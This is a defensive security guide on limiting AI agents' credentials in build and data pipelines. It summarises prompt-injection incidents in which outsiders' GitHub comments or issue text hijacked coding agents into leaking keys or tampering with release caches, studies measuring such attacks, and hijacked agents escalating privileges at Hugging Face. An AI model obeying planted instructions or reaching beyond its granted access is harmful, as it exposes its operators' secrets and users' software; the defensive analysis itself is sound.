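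The list covers only files, but other parts of the malware search the running environment, CI runners, Amazon's cloud, Kubernetes and Vault. An inventory that checks only a dozen well-known files could miss most of what this malware would collect. The threat is also current. In November, Pandya (2026) reported in *Shai-Hulud Descendant Surfaces in Malicious Ruby Gem That Steals Credentials* that a descendant of the malware had appeared in a Ruby package.

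An inventory can also miss copies of a secret. GitGuardian studied 6,943 machines compromised in an earlier wave and found 33,185 different secrets in 294,842 places. On average, each secret that still worked appeared in eight places on the same machine, according to The Hacker News (2026). Deleting one copy would leave about seven. These machines had all run malicious packages, so they may not be typical. But 59% of them were CI/CD runners rather than personal workstations, so it makes sense to search the build system as closely as the laptops.

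Code searches also miss credentials that people paste elsewhere. In GitGuardian's data, about 28% of incidents came only from outside code repositories, in places such as collaboration tools. The retailer's emailed hosting token is an example.

Some credentials are created only when a process requests them. A job that uses workload identity federation may have no credentials on its disk, so a scanner reports it as clean, but the job can obtain a powerful token in a second. The inventory must therefore list what each process can request as well as what it holds. The agents at Hugging Face got the storage driver's tokens by requesting them.

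An intruder could use the inventory to find credentials, so the retailer should keep it where none of its agents can read it, particularly if it shows which entries are honeytokens.

### From what an agent can reach to what it can finish

OpenAI's guide offers three measures for judging a deployment. The *reachable surface* is the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take and where it can send things. The *effective blast radius* is the harm still possible with the security controls in place. The *maximum completed effect* is the most consequential result the agent can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision.

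OpenAI gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. It can read sensitive records and prepare messages to outsiders, so its reachable surface is broad. Requiring a person to approve each message limits what the agent can send, but the agent can still read the records and get the data out through any other permitted route.

The guide turns this into questions for a reviewer. What can the agent read, change or cause? Which systems, credentials and outside destinations can it reach? Which results would be irreversible, costly, subject to regulation or hard to detect? Which untrusted inputs can influence its plan? What independent limit still holds if someone deceives the agent or it makes a mistake?

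The retailer's support assistant resembles OpenAI's example, and an employee approves every reply it writes. Even with this check, its maximum completed effect is the loss of the shop's database and backups, because the mailbox exposes the hosting token and the hosting company doesn't require approval for deletions. Before the inventory, the team would have said that the worst the assistant could do was leak email.

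### Five tiers of harm

Attackers can gather every credential available and work out afterwards what each one unlocks, as The Hacker News' *Shai-Hulud's Reach Just Grew to 469 Credential Locations* (2026) observes. Defenders have limited time, so they need to decide which credentials to handle first. They can rank them by maximum completed effect, using five tiers.

**Tier 1** contains the credentials that can issue other credentials, such as Hugging Face's signing key and shared cluster connector, because every limit on other credentials depends on them. Credentials that can only read secrets belong here too, because a thief who can read a password doesn't need to create one. By Delinea's count, ten of the twelve steps in the Hugging Face escalation were reads. For the same reason, Kubernetes' built-in "view" role can see most objects in a namespace but not secrets. Secrets contain the credentials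 of other program identities, so Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization* describes reading them as "a form of privilege escalation".

**Tier 2: credentials that change what others run.** The main examples are write access to a code repository and the right to publish a package. Hugging Face's GitHub App belonged to this tier. Anyone who holds such a credential can put code on other people's machines, where it runs with those machines' credentials. In November 2026 an attacker used 4,837 stolen GitHub accounts to plant a program that stole secrets from build jobs, and it ran in at least 1,806 repositories, according to The Hacker News' *Attacker Used 4,837 Hijacked GitHub Accounts to Run a CI Secret Stealer* (2026).

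These credentials are also common in stolen collections. A Shai-Hulud wave stole working secrets in November 2025, and the ten largest categories held 2,463 of them, including 1,071 GitHub tokens (Security Boulevard, 2025). A token's tier depends on what it permits rather than on its type. Elastic's *Threat Command* describes a version of the worm that spreads only if it finds an npm token that can write packages and publish them without two-factor authentication. A token that can only download packages would be in the lowest tier.

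**Tier 3 credentials can destroy data together with its backups.** Deleting both may make the loss permanent, whereas deleting only the data causes an outage until it is restored from backup. A key that can send large payments doesn't fit neatly into any tier, but it belongs here because the money may be just as hard to get back.

**Tier 4: credentials that read sensitive data in bulk.** The order of tiers 3 and 4 is the most debatable, because a company can't undo a disclosure either. For the retailer, losing every order and every backup would stop the business, while a leak of orders would be expensive but survivable. A clinic that keeps an offline copy of its records might reasonably reverse the two.

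**Tier 5: everything else**, such as a key that posts chat messages or reads a public catalogue.

Each credential takes the highest tier it can reach, including through other credentials it exposes. This rule raises two of the retailer's credentials. The mailbox token, which appears to give bulk read access to data, rises to tier 3 because it exposes the hosting token. The store token, which someone had filed as low-risk because it was "read-only", rises to tier 1.

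Within a tier, the team puts first the credential that the most jobs can read. If that is equal, a credential exposed to jobs that process untrusted content comes before one that is not, and after that the one with the longest remaining life comes first. Here is the retailer's order:

| Rank | Credential | Tier | Entry points that can read it | What settles its place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Store token | 1 | 1 | Never expires |
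| 2 | Administrator key | 1 | 1 | Expires in 40 days |
| 3 | Publishing key | 2 | 2 | The pipeline can read it through the store |
| 4 | Repository token | 2 | 1 | Only the build job can read it |
| 5 | Hosting token | 3 | 2 | The pipeline and the assistant can both reach it |
| 6 | Mailbox token | 3 | 1 | Only the assistant has it |
| 7 | Warehouse login | 4 | 1 | Alone in its tier |
| 8 | Chat key | 5 | 1 | Alone in its tier |

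The store token ranks above the administrator key, which can do anything in the cloud account, because whoever holds the store token can read that key and its replacement after the team changes it. The repository token and publishing key would also move up if code pushed or published with them ran on a machine that held a stronger credential, such as a developer's laptop with an administrator login.

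### Counting the routes to the worst outcomes

The ranking shows only which credentials are dangerous, so the team can count routes to find which change would help most. The retailer's two worst outcomes are someone deleting the shop's database and its backups, and someone releasing altered code in the retailer's name. A route starts at an entry point and ends at the first credential that can cause the outcome by itself.

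Three routes lead to deletion:

- Review pipeline → store token → administrator key
- Review pipeline → store token → hosting token
- Support assistant → mailbox token → hosting token

Four lead to altered code:

- Build job → repository token
- Build job → publishing key
- Review pipeline → store token → administrator key, which can replace the live shop
- Review pipeline → store token → publishing key

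Altered code in the live shop could also empty the database's tables, but the count excludes this because the shop's login can't touch the backups. The team can now work out the separate effect of each possible change.

| Change | Routes to deletion | Routes to altered code | Entry points that can still cause either |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Limit the store token to the warehouse login | 1 | 2 | 2 |
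| Take the administrator key out of the store | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Stop the hosting token from deleting backups | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Replace the hosting token, so the emailed copy fails | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Let the repository token propose changes but not merge them | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Move the publishing key out of the build job | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Replace all eight credentials | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Limiting the store token removes four of the seven routes without disrupting the pipeline, which fetches only the warehouse login. Replacing all eight credentials takes far more work but removes no more routes than replacing the hosting token alone, because the jobs receive the new versions and only the forgotten copy in the mailbox stops working.

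The last column corrects a weakness in the route counts. Taking the administrator key out of the store removes two routes, but an attacker who controls the pipeline loses little because it can still cause both outcomes by other means. The counts also give hard and easy routes equal weight. It is safest to assume that removing the only route to an outcome helps more than cutting four routes to three. Limiting the store token and stopping the hosting token from deleting backups would together leave no listed route to deletion and two routes to altered code, both from the build job.

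The team should then rank the credentials again. With the limit in place, the store token falls to tier 4, and none of the three entry points can reach the administrator key.

A list of eight credentials fits on a page, but a company with thousands needs software. *Scalable Privilege Analysis for Multi-Cloud Big Data Platforms* (2025) proposes a graph method that finds chains of several roles in large data platforms. A computer can easily follow the chains from one starting point, but finding the worst combination of starting points is much harder. *Using Constraint Programming and Graph Representation Learning* defines blast radius as the number of data stores an attacker can access, and studies which *k* users an attacker should compromise to maximize it. The paper proves that this problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently.

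A simple shortcut is to choose the user who exposes the most, then the one who adds the most to that, and so on. For problems of this type, it always achieves at least 63% of the true maximum, because overlap can only reduce what each new user adds. Among the retailer's entry points, the pipeline exposes five credentials, the assistant three and the build job two, but they overlap, so once an attacker has the pipeline, the assistant adds only two and the build job one.

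### Why not multiply likelihood by impact?

Many organisations rank risks differently, by rating likelihood and impact from one to five and multiplying the two. Suppose the retailer did this. The administrator key would get 5 for impact but only 2 for likelihood, because it stays in the secret store, for a score of 10. The warehouse login would get 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, for a score of 12. The chat key would get 2 and 5, for a score of 10. A login that can read the warehouse would then rank above a key that can delete it, and the chat key would tie with the administrator key.

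These ratings are ordinal, meaning they only put things in order. An impact of 5 is worse than an impact of 3, but nobody has measured how much worse. The team could just as well label the five levels of impact 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. The levels would stay in the same order, but the administrator key would score 20,000 and the warehouse login 400, reversing their ranking even though the credentials haven't changed.

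The team also rated each credential separately. It thought theft of the administrator key unlikely because the key was in the store, but the pipeline can fetch the key with the store token, which is as exposed as the warehouse login. If the team raises the likelihood of theft to 4, the key scores 20 and moves to the top of the ranking. The team made this mistake because it didn't trace which credentials give access to others, and the same omission would distort any ranking method, including tiers.

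Multiplying likelihood by harm is sound when both are real quantities. A 2% chance per year of losing $5 million is an expected loss of $100,000 a year, which a team can compare with the cost of a fix. But few organisations have a defensible figure for how often an agent will misuse a particular token, and incident rates from laboratory tests don't provide one.

Another shortcut is to test which leaked secrets still work and deal with those first. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding secrets, considers this flawed as the only criterion. In its data, 46% of critical secrets could not be checked automatically, because a plain password or private key doesn't show which service to try it on. Many of the secrets that passed a check could do little harm.

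Likelihood affects the ranking only within a tier, so an issuing credential that only one well-guarded job can read will rank above a destructive token that sits in every developer's project folder. Starting from entry points reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because it excludes only the credentials that no agent or untrusted content can reach. The ranking also leaves out how much work each fix takes. The retailer's hosting token ranks fifth but may take minutes to replace, whereas the team must find out what else depends on the store token before limiting it. The team can reasonably replace the hosting token that afternoon and start on the store token the next day.

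## Narrowing credentials in build and release pipelines

After the retailer limits its store token and removes the hosting token's permission to delete backups, code can still be altered from the build job through either the repository token or the publishing key. To prevent this, the team has to change how its build system issues credentials.

GitHub Actions, GitHub's built-in CI/CD service, is the example here because most of the recent incidents and studies concern it. Other services have related problems. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven attack scenarios against live workflows from four AI providers, and two of the attacks also worked on GitLab and Hugging Face.

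A GitHub *workflow* is a file in the repository that defines which jobs GitHub runs and when, for instance after every pull request. Each job is a series of steps that execute on a runner. A step is either a command or an *action*, a reusable component that often comes from someone else's repository.

### A read-only token for every job

GitHub gives each job its own token for the repository, and the token stops working when the job ends. A default setting and the `permissions` block in the workflow file determine what the token can do. Older repositories may still give every job a token with write access, so the team should set the default to read-only and grant more access to individual jobs. A test job usually needs only `contents: read`.

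The retailer's build job uses a stored token that an engineer created, which the team can replace with the job token. The agent that repairs failing tests is harder to restrict because it has to save its repair on a branch, and this requires `contents: write`, which covers every branch. The main branch therefore needs a rule that accepts only pull requests a person has approved. The team should also turn off the setting that lets jobs create and approve pull requests. An engineer then has to open the pull request from the agent's branch, which takes a few seconds.

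An agent holding the job token also can't change workflow files, so it can't rewrite the release job. It can still change the scripts that the release job runs, which is another reason to protect the main branch.

### Separate jobs for agents and for secrets

Making a job's token read-only does not protect the other secrets in that job. In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan, with help from two Johns Hopkins University researchers, disclosed that outsiders could hijack three AI agents through text they posted on GitHub. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* identifies them as Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. According to VPNCentral's *GitHub comments can hijack Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and Copilot*, the Anthropic tool exposed its model key and the job token, the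 Google tool exposed its model key, and Copilot exposed the job token and several of its own credentials.

The Johns Hopkins group then measured how common the weakness is in 112,568 GitHub workflows from active repositories and 9,154 templates for n8n, a tool for automating business tasks (Fendley, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Comment and Control*). Their program worked out whether an outsider's text could reach an agent, how the workflow presented that text to the model, and which tools the agent could actually use. It then wrote and refined attacks against private copies of the repositories loaded with fake secrets. Credential theft counted as successful only if a fake secret appeared somewhere an outsider could read it. The program hijacked 4,174 GitHub workflows and eight n8n templates.

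Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, traced how text from outsiders flows through 13,392 workflows that use AI actions, and confirmed that 496 (about 3.7%) were exploitable. The Johns Hopkins study found about the same rate, but this is probably a coincidence, because Wang and colleagues sampled only workflows with AI actions, while the Johns Hopkins study sampled active repositories in general.

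Few of the available actions let a maintainer specify who may trigger them. Wang and colleagues found only 21 that do among 1,033 marketed as AI-assisted. That is under 3% even after excluding the 301 that turned out not to use a language model.

Keeping a secret out of the job is safer than restricting the agent's commands, which stops only some attackers. Fendley and colleagues compared attack methods on nine combinations of action and model. Two general jailbreaking techniques never extracted a secret from the actions that restricted commands, but the team's own program, which adapted to each workflow, succeeded against all nine combinations in an average of between two and six attempts. Some filters, for example, kept secrets from the commands an agent ran but left them in the agent's own process.

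The retailer can split its build job in two and keep the release secrets in the job that doesn't run the agent. The agent's job reads text written by outsiders, so it should get only a narrowly scoped job token. It also needs a key for its model provider, unless a credential broker supplies it. That key should be used only for this job and have a spending limit.

The data passed between jobs also matters. Wang and colleagues describe a workflow in OpenAI's Codex repository in which an agent chose labels for each new issue (a bug report or request) and a second job applied them. Whoever wrote the issue could influence the second job through the agent's answer. A wrong label does little harm, but the same design would be dangerous if the second job used the answer as a file name or a command. The second job should accept only values from a fixed list, or leave the result for a person to check.

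This has already led to a malicious release. In the Clinejection case, which Wang and colleagues cite, an attacker used text in an issue to steer an agent that had no role in publishing. The attacker then used the agent to tamper with cached files that the release workflow later loaded, and published an unauthorised package.

Fendley and colleagues also recommend letting only authorised users start an agent. They point out that this restriction fails if a maintainer approves text that contains hidden instructions, or if an outsider edits the text after approval. The job should therefore show the approver the raw text and process exactly that version. Outside contributors will have to wait for a maintainer, which is a real drawback for a project that uses an agent to answer them quickly.

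### An approver for release secrets

GitHub can store a secret for the whole repository or for an *environment*, a named group of secrets with its own rules. Any workflow on any branch can use a repository secret, so anyone who can push a workflow file can take the secret. A job gets an environment secret only if it names the environment and satisfies its rules. The useful rules are to require approval from a particular person and to accept only jobs from the main branch.

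A campaign that security firms call GhostAction shows how exposed repository secrets are. *Credential-Stealing GitHub Actions Workflows Planted in Tens of Thousands of Repositories* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that, between 7 and 9 October, attackers used more than 500 GitHub accounts to add a secret-stealing workflow to tens of thousands of repositories. They had most likely found the owners' personal access tokens in earlier leaks. With one developer's account, they reached 318 repositories in 16 minutes. The workflow posed as a security audit and collected each repository's named secrets. It also searched the code and its history for cloud and AI keys, including keys committed by mistake and later deleted.

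The first credential stolen was a personal token that could change workflow files in every repository its owner controlled. A token limited to one repository, or one without permission to edit workflows, would have contained the attack. Keeping secrets in environments that require approval would also have helped, because the planted workflow could not have read them until someone approved it. Approvers still have to check which workflow they are approving, since the name "Security Audit" sounds harmless. If the stolen token belongs to an administrator, the thief can remove the approval rule first.

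None of this protects a key in the repository's history. The owner has to replace it.

Goel warns that people who approve too many requests stop reading them. The retailer should therefore ask for approval only when a job publishes or deploys something, and let tests run without it.

### Replacing stored cloud keys with federation

Suppose the retailer's release job has to upload the shop's new files to a storage folder in AWS. Workload identity federation lets the job do this without a stored AWS key. The exchange uses a standard called OpenID Connect (OIDC) and goes as follows:

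1. An administrator registers GitHub with AWS as an issuer of identity statements. The administrator also creates a role that can write to that one folder, and attaches a trust rule describing which jobs may use it.
2. When the release job runs, it requests an identity statement from GitHub. Its `permissions` block must include `id-token: write`. Despite the name, GitHub explains, this doesn't let the job modify anything. It only allows the request.
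3. GitHub returns a signed token that describes the job in fields called *claims*, such as the repository, the branch, the environment and the event that started the job.
4. The job sends the token to AWS, which checks GitHub's signature and compares the claims with the trust rule.
5. If they match, AWS returns a short-lived credential with the role's permissions.

The trust rule narrows access, and it is easy to get wrong. GitHub's *OpenID Connect reference* lists more than two dozen claims, but most rules use only the *audience* and the *subject*. The audience identifies the token's intended recipient. The subject is a string that combines several facts about the job. If the job specifies an environment, the subject contains it. Otherwise, the subject ends in `pull_request` if a pull request started the job, and contains the branch or tag if not.

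In simplified notation, this is a rule that is too loose:

```
audience is       sts.amazonaws.com
subject matches   repo:example-shop/storefront:*
```

This is the corrected one:

```
audience is       sts.amazonaws.com
subject is        repo:example-shop/storefront:environment:production
```

The asterisk in the loose rule matches anything. The table shows which jobs each rule admits, assuming the job has permission to request an identity token. Requiring that permission gives little protection, because anyone who can add a workflow to a branch can grant it in the same file.

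| Job | Loose rule | Corrected rule |
|---|---|---|
| Release job in the production environment | Admitted | Admitted |
| Test job on the main branch | Admitted | Refused |
| Agent's repair job on a side branch | Admitted | Refused |
| Pull-request job that names no environment | Admitted | Refused |
| Job in the staging environment | Admitted | Refused |
| New job on a side branch that names production | Admitted | Admitted if the environment's own rules let it run |
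| Job in any other repository | Refused | Refused |

The production environment needs its own rules, because without them anyone who can push a branch can write a job that names that environment and gets the credential. GitHub recommends such rules for any environment that a trust rule mentions.

A rule that checks only that a workflow runs from the main branch would still have admitted the October campaign's workflow, because the attackers added it to the default branch. That workflow looked for stored secrets and isn't reported to have requested cloud credentials this way, but a later version could do so.

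Wildcards are common partly because GitHub's AWS guide has used one as an example. According to Classmethod, teams also used wildcards to admit everything in the repository because a rule on the subject claim alone could not require both a branch and an environment. Teams can now enforce both by restricting the environment to the main branch. GitHub also lets an organisation add other claims to the subject, including the exact workflow file.

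A rule that checks only the audience is much worse. Wiz's *Avoiding mistakes with AWS OIDC integration conditions* shows that the documentation recommends the same audience value to every AWS customer, so that value doesn't identify anyone. trackr.live's *A Wildcard in Your OIDC Trust Policy Trusts Every Repo* explains that any repository on GitHub can therefore use the role, whoever owns it.

If the retailer gave up its GitHub name, a stranger who registered it could once have run jobs with the same subject. Repositories created after 15 July 2026 therefore have permanent ID numbers in their subjects, and older ones can opt in. Renaming or transferring an older repository now also switches it to the new format. A trust rule that matches the old subject exactly will then reject the repository's jobs, so a rule for the new subject should be in place before the rename or transfer.

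Federation doesn't narrow the role itself, so an administrator role would still give the release job administrator access.

### Publishing packages without a stored token

Package registries can accept the same kind of identity statement. In *trusted publishing*, a package's owner specifies on npm which repository and workflow may publish it, and npm accepts a short-lived token from that workflow instead of a stored key. The retailer can set this up for its plug-in and delete the publishing key from the build job and the secret store.

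*TanStack and the provenance gap* describes this arrangement at TanStack, a widely used family of JavaScript libraries. Nobody there publishes to npm by hand. The release workflow also signs each package and publishes a *provenance record* of the repository and workflow that produced the package. Security guides recommend this set-up, so TanStack is a good test of the claim that short-lived tokens solve the problem.

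### How an attacker published as TanStack

On 11 May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages within six minutes, without stealing an npm token. *CVE-2026-45321* (2026), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), says npm accepted the packages through TanStack's legitimate publisher identity and that the publishing workflow was unmodified.

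Tanner Linsley of TanStack published an account the same day, which traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces. The account begins with a workflow that measured how much a pull request would increase the size of the packages. The workflow built outsiders' code, and its type of trigger skips GitHub's approval for first-time contributors. The workflow's author had anticipated trouble and given the job read-only permissions. But jobs also save downloaded components in a shared cache to speed up later runs, and the `permissions` block doesn't control writing to that cache. The attacker's pull request left altered components there.

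Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer merged an unrelated change. The release job started, loaded the cache and ran the altered components. The job had permission to request identity tokens because it needed one to publish. The malware obtained a token and used it to publish directly to npm. The job's own publishing step never ran because the tests had failed.

Linsley is slightly inconsistent about how the malware got the token. In the timeline, the malware requests one using the job's permission, but in the analysis of causes, as in the NVD entry, it reads one from the runner's memory. The remedy is the same either way, because both methods require running code inside a job that has the permission.

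The first malicious packages appeared about five minutes after the release job began. A shorter token lifetime would not have helped, because any token that lasts long enough for the real release also gives malware in the same job time to use it.

The provenance records looked valid because they correctly stated that the packages came from TanStack's repository and release workflow. Runtime Verification's *What the TanStack npm compromise tells us about software trust* (2026) notes that npm had no reason to treat them as anything other than legitimate, signed releases. Borecraft (2026) calls this the first documented npm worm whose packages carried valid provenance at the third level of SLSA, a standard for build security. Provenance can expose a package that someone published from a laptop with a stolen key, but it does not show which workflow step published the package or whether the components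 the workflow loaded were clean.

The malware belonged to the Shai-Hulud family and used the credentials it stole to infect more packages. This wider wave, known as Mini Shai-Hulud, had reached at least 169 packages and 373 versions by the next day, by Borecraft's count. One victim was Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. The company said an outside investigation found no tampering with the code it delivers to users.

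Short-lived tokens limited the attack but did not prevent it. The attacker could publish only while a release job was running, and the two batches of malicious versions match two runs that maintainers had started by merging changes. A stolen static token would not have had that limit. Short-lived tokens also leave less for malware to steal from the machines it infects. But once the attacker's code was inside the release job, it published malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes.

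If the release job had never loaded a shared cache, it would have built from clean components and the attack would have failed. Moving publication into a separate job and allowing only that job to request identity tokens would also have stopped the attack. The malware ran where the tests ran, so it would have found no token, and the failed tests would have kept the publishing job from starting.

The separate job alone would not stop a more careful attacker, who could avoid breaking the tests and alter the finished package before handing it over. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports TanStack's view that the attack might have gone unnoticed far longer if it hadn't broken the tests. Outside researchers reported the attack within about half an hour, and TanStack had no alerts of its own. An automatic message to maintainers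 whenever npm receives a new version would be an easy addition.

Linsley also complains that trusted publishing involves no review of individual releases. A protected environment with a required approver can add that review. npm lets a package owner require a particular environment as well as a workflow, so it would refuse a token from any job outside that environment. The approver would see that someone had requested a release, but not whether the package was clean.

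TanStack has since removed the risky trigger from its CI workflows and disabled the component cache in its release pipeline, according to VPNCentral's *TanStack npm Packages Hit by Supply Chain Attack Targeting CI Credentials*. It also pinned every third-party action to an exact commit. Linsley considers unpinned actions a separate risk that played no part in this attack.

### Fixing actions to an exact commit

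A workflow usually refers to an action by a version tag such as `v4`. Anyone who can push to the action's repository can move that tag to different code, and every workflow that uses the tag will run the new code next time. This happened in March 2025 to tj-actions/changed-files, an action that lists the files a change affects. *Harden GitHub Actions* uses the case to show how a compromised action can steal secrets from the repositories that rely on it. The TanStack attacker later reused the tj-actions attacker's script for reading a runner's memory.

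GitHub warns that a single compromised action may reach every secret configured for the repository, and may be able to write to the repository with the job token. The defence is to refer to the action by its full commit hash, a 40-character identifier for one exact version. A workflow fixed to an earlier commit of tj-actions would have kept running the old code. GitHub also advises checking that the hash comes from the action's own repository, since a copy can contain commits that the maintainers never accepted.

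*Pin GitHub Actions* examined the 10,000 most popular GitHub repositories in June 2025 and found that only 3% of those using Actions had pinned all of them to a commit hash. The figure predates most of the attacks described here and may have risen. An organisation can now make GitHub enforce pinning in all its repositories, as Lullabot's *Always pin GitHub Actions to a commit hash* (2026) recommends.

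An action pinned to a commit hash no longer receives security updates automatically. A tool such as Dependabot can propose each update as a pull request, but someone has to review it, and merging it unreviewed brings back most of the risk. A pinned action can also download other code while it runs, and the hash doesn't cover that code.

People who publish actions can also protect their users. The Eclipse Foundation's *Don't become the next Trivy*, named after a security scanner that attackers compromised in 2026, advises projects to forbid anyone from moving or deleting release tags and to stop using personal access tokens to automate releases.

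### Isolating self-hosted runners

On its own runners, GitHub gives each job a fresh virtual machine and discards it afterwards. Some organisations instead run jobs on their own machines, for speed or to reach internal systems. There, one job can leave something behind for the next, and every job may be able to use the machine's cloud identity and network access. Narrow job tokens don't limit either risk.

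ConSol advises never attaching a self-hosted runner to a public repository, because any user can open a pull request that runs code on it. For private repositories, it recommends runners that serve a single job, and runner groups that control which repositories can use which machines. An agent's jobs should have their own runner group, on machines that can't reach production systems. The retailer already uses GitHub-hosted runners, so it can skip this step.

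### What each step answers and what it costs

| Step | Failure it would have stopped or limited | Cost to developers |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only job token | Writing to a repository with a job token taken from a hijacked agent | Jobs fail until someone adds the permissions they need |
| Separate jobs with no shared cache | The Johns Hopkins attacks on release secrets, Clinejection, TanStack | More jobs to maintain, and slower releases because each one downloads its components again |
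| Protected environment | Theft of release secrets in the October campaign | Someone has to be available for every release |
| Federation with an exact trust rule | Theft of stored cloud keys in the October campaign | Set-up for each role, and a broken release if someone renames the repository first |
| Trusted publishing | Theft of stored npm tokens | No release by hand when the pipeline is down |
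| Actions fixed to a commit | tj-actions | A steady stream of updates to review |
| Isolated self-hosted runners | None of these incidents in particular | Slower starts and machine images to maintain |

The retailer can replace its stored repository token and pin its actions in an afternoon. Splitting the build job takes longer because the team first has to find out which steps depend on a secret. It is still the change most worth making, since the approver and the exact trust rule protect little if the release job also runs an agent or loads files that a stranger could have altered. Once the job is split, an attacker who controls the agent can propose altered code but can't release it unless the pull request's reviewer approves it.

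## Narrowing credentials in data pipelines

A data pipeline needs the same split as a build system, with outsiders' content in one job and the valuable credentials in another. But a pipeline has to change the company's data, so the team can't simply make its credentials read-only. The team must decide which tables each job may change, and how.

The retailer's nightly orders job copies customers' orders from the shop's database into the data warehouse, and the team now wants to add an agent that repairs failed runs. The job wasn't on the team's list of entry points, though it arguably belonged there even before this change, because the orders include delivery notes that customers type.

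### Where pipeline credentials sit

A scheduler starts jobs at their scheduled times and usually stores the logins they need. Apache Airflow's *Airflow Security Model* explains how this widely used scheduler protects those logins, which it calls *connections*. Since version 3, Airflow has hidden the secret values in its web interface, and the workers that run tasks no longer need a password for Airflow's own database. Each task instead receives a short-lived token and uses it to request what it needs. However, the token isn't restricted to the task's own workflow, so a running task can read every connection in the installation and start or rerun any other workflow.

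Someone who can edit workflow files can reach even more. Airflow doesn't check or sandbox those files, and it runs some of their code in components that can access its database. That code may also be able to find the key used to sign task tokens.

Worker machines hold credentials in environment variables and temporary files, and may also have their own cloud identity. Analysts' notebooks, documents that combine code with its results, are often where credentials are handled least carefully. A notebook may contain a password that someone typed in to test a query, and a scheduled notebook may run under its author's personal login, which gives access to far more tables than the notebook uses.

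A pipeline's warehouse accounts and storage keys can permit more than their names suggest. In the data warehouse Snowflake, for example, permission to write to an internal file area also allows removing files from it, according to Snowflake's *Access control privileges*.

### Parsing outside data without secrets

A worker that opens outsiders' files should hold no credentials worth stealing, because the intrusion into Hugging Face's systems began with a hostile dataset. The retailer can split its review pipeline between two workers. The first gets two temporary links, one to read a single file of reviews and one to write a single result. It has no storage key, data warehouse login or secret-store token. It converts the file, writes the result and shuts down. The second worker has the data warehouse login but never opens the original file. It accepts only rows with the expected columns and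 loads their contents as plain text.

The agent that cleans the reviews should run on the first worker, because converting a file doesn't remove instructions planted in its text. It needs only a capped key for its model provider there, as the build job's agent does.

The team should also switch off the first worker's default Kubernetes token and block access to the cloud metadata service at the network level, because a filter inside the parsing program isn't enough. Elastic reports that Hugging Face's list of permitted addresses stopped early attempts to reach the metadata service through the dataset loader. The list gave no protection once agents could run their own commands on a worker.

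On AWS, a team can require the newer version of the metadata service and limit its replies to one network hop, so that they reach the machine but not ordinary pods on it. Pods that share the machine's own network connection can still receive the replies, so the team should forbid parsing workers from sharing it.

Blocking access to the metadata service for every worker can break the ones that need it to log in. CData's *ADO.NET Provider for Snowflake* describes a database connector that can log in with a cloud identity instead of a stored key. On all three major clouds, the connector gets its proof of identity from the metadata service. The team should therefore block access for the parsing workers first, and check how the loading workers log in before extending the block to them.

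### Separate accounts for the orders job

The orders, stock and marketing jobs all log in to Snowflake with an account called `loader`. The jobs created 40 of the warehouse's 60 tables. `loader` can also read the other 20, which hold finance data, because someone once needed a report.

Snowflake attaches permissions to roles and assigns roles to user accounts. According to Snowflake's *Overview of Access Control*, the role that creates a table owns it by default. An owner can alter or drop the table, so an agent using a role that created 40 tables could drop all of them while trying to fix one failed load.

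The team replaces this access with three accounts, each with its own role:

- The load job adds the night's orders to two staging tables, one for orders and one for the items in each order.
- The promotion job checks the new rows, copies them into the two matching live tables and then clears the staging tables.
- The repair agent reads the staging tables to find out what went wrong.

This works because Snowflake has separate privileges for reading, inserting, updating and deleting rows. Its REFERENCES privilege lets the agent see a table's structure but not its data, so the agent can compare the columns of the staging and live tables without seeing past orders.

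| Number of tables the account can | `loader`, before | Load job | Promotion job | Repair agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 60 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Add rows to | 40 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Delete rows from | 40 | 0 | 2 (staging only) | 0 |
| Alter | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drop | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These are the agent's permissions in full. The first line gives it computing power, which Snowflake confusingly calls a warehouse.

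```sql
GRANT USAGE ON WAREHOUSE repair_compute TO ROLE orders_repair;
GRANT USAGE ON DATABASE shop TO ROLE orders_repair;
GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA shop.staging TO ROLE orders_repair;
GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA shop.live TO ROLE orders_repair;
GRANT SELECT ON TABLE shop.staging.orders TO ROLE orders_repair;
GRANT SELECT ON TABLE shop.staging.order_items TO ROLE orders_repair;
GRANT REFERENCES ON TABLE shop.live.orders TO ROLE orders_repair;
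GRANT REFERENCES ON TABLE shop.live.order_items TO ROLE orders_repair;
```

A separate role that no job uses now owns the tables, and engineers switch to it to change a table's structure. Ownership needs its own step because nobody can revoke it; according to Snowflake's *GRANT OWNERSHIP*, it can only pass from one role to another. The command can keep or remove the table's existing permissions, and removing them is safer here because the team is about to grant new ones.

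Staging helps only if the promotion job's checks are independent of the load job. The promotion job rejects duplicate order numbers and compares the number of orders and their total value with figures it reads directly from the shop's database, for which it needs its own read-only login. If it took the figures from the load job, anyone who controlled that job could supply false orders and matching figures.

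The agent also needs a way to rerun the job. The agent shouldn't run as an Airflow task, because the task's token would let it read every connection, including the promotion job's. The team can run the agent outside Airflow and give it an account for Airflow's public interface, where an administrator can limit its permissions to a single workflow. The agent can then read the orders job's logs and rerun the job. If the workflow file needs a change, the agent opens a pull request for an engineer to review.

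The logs need checking because Airflow masks only the secrets it recognises. A task that prints all its environment variables may therefore expose a password to the agent.

If someone hijacks the agent after these changes, they can read one night's orders and rerun the load, but they can't access the order history. One night's names and addresses would still be a serious leak, which the retailer could reduce by leaving out the columns the agent doesn't need.

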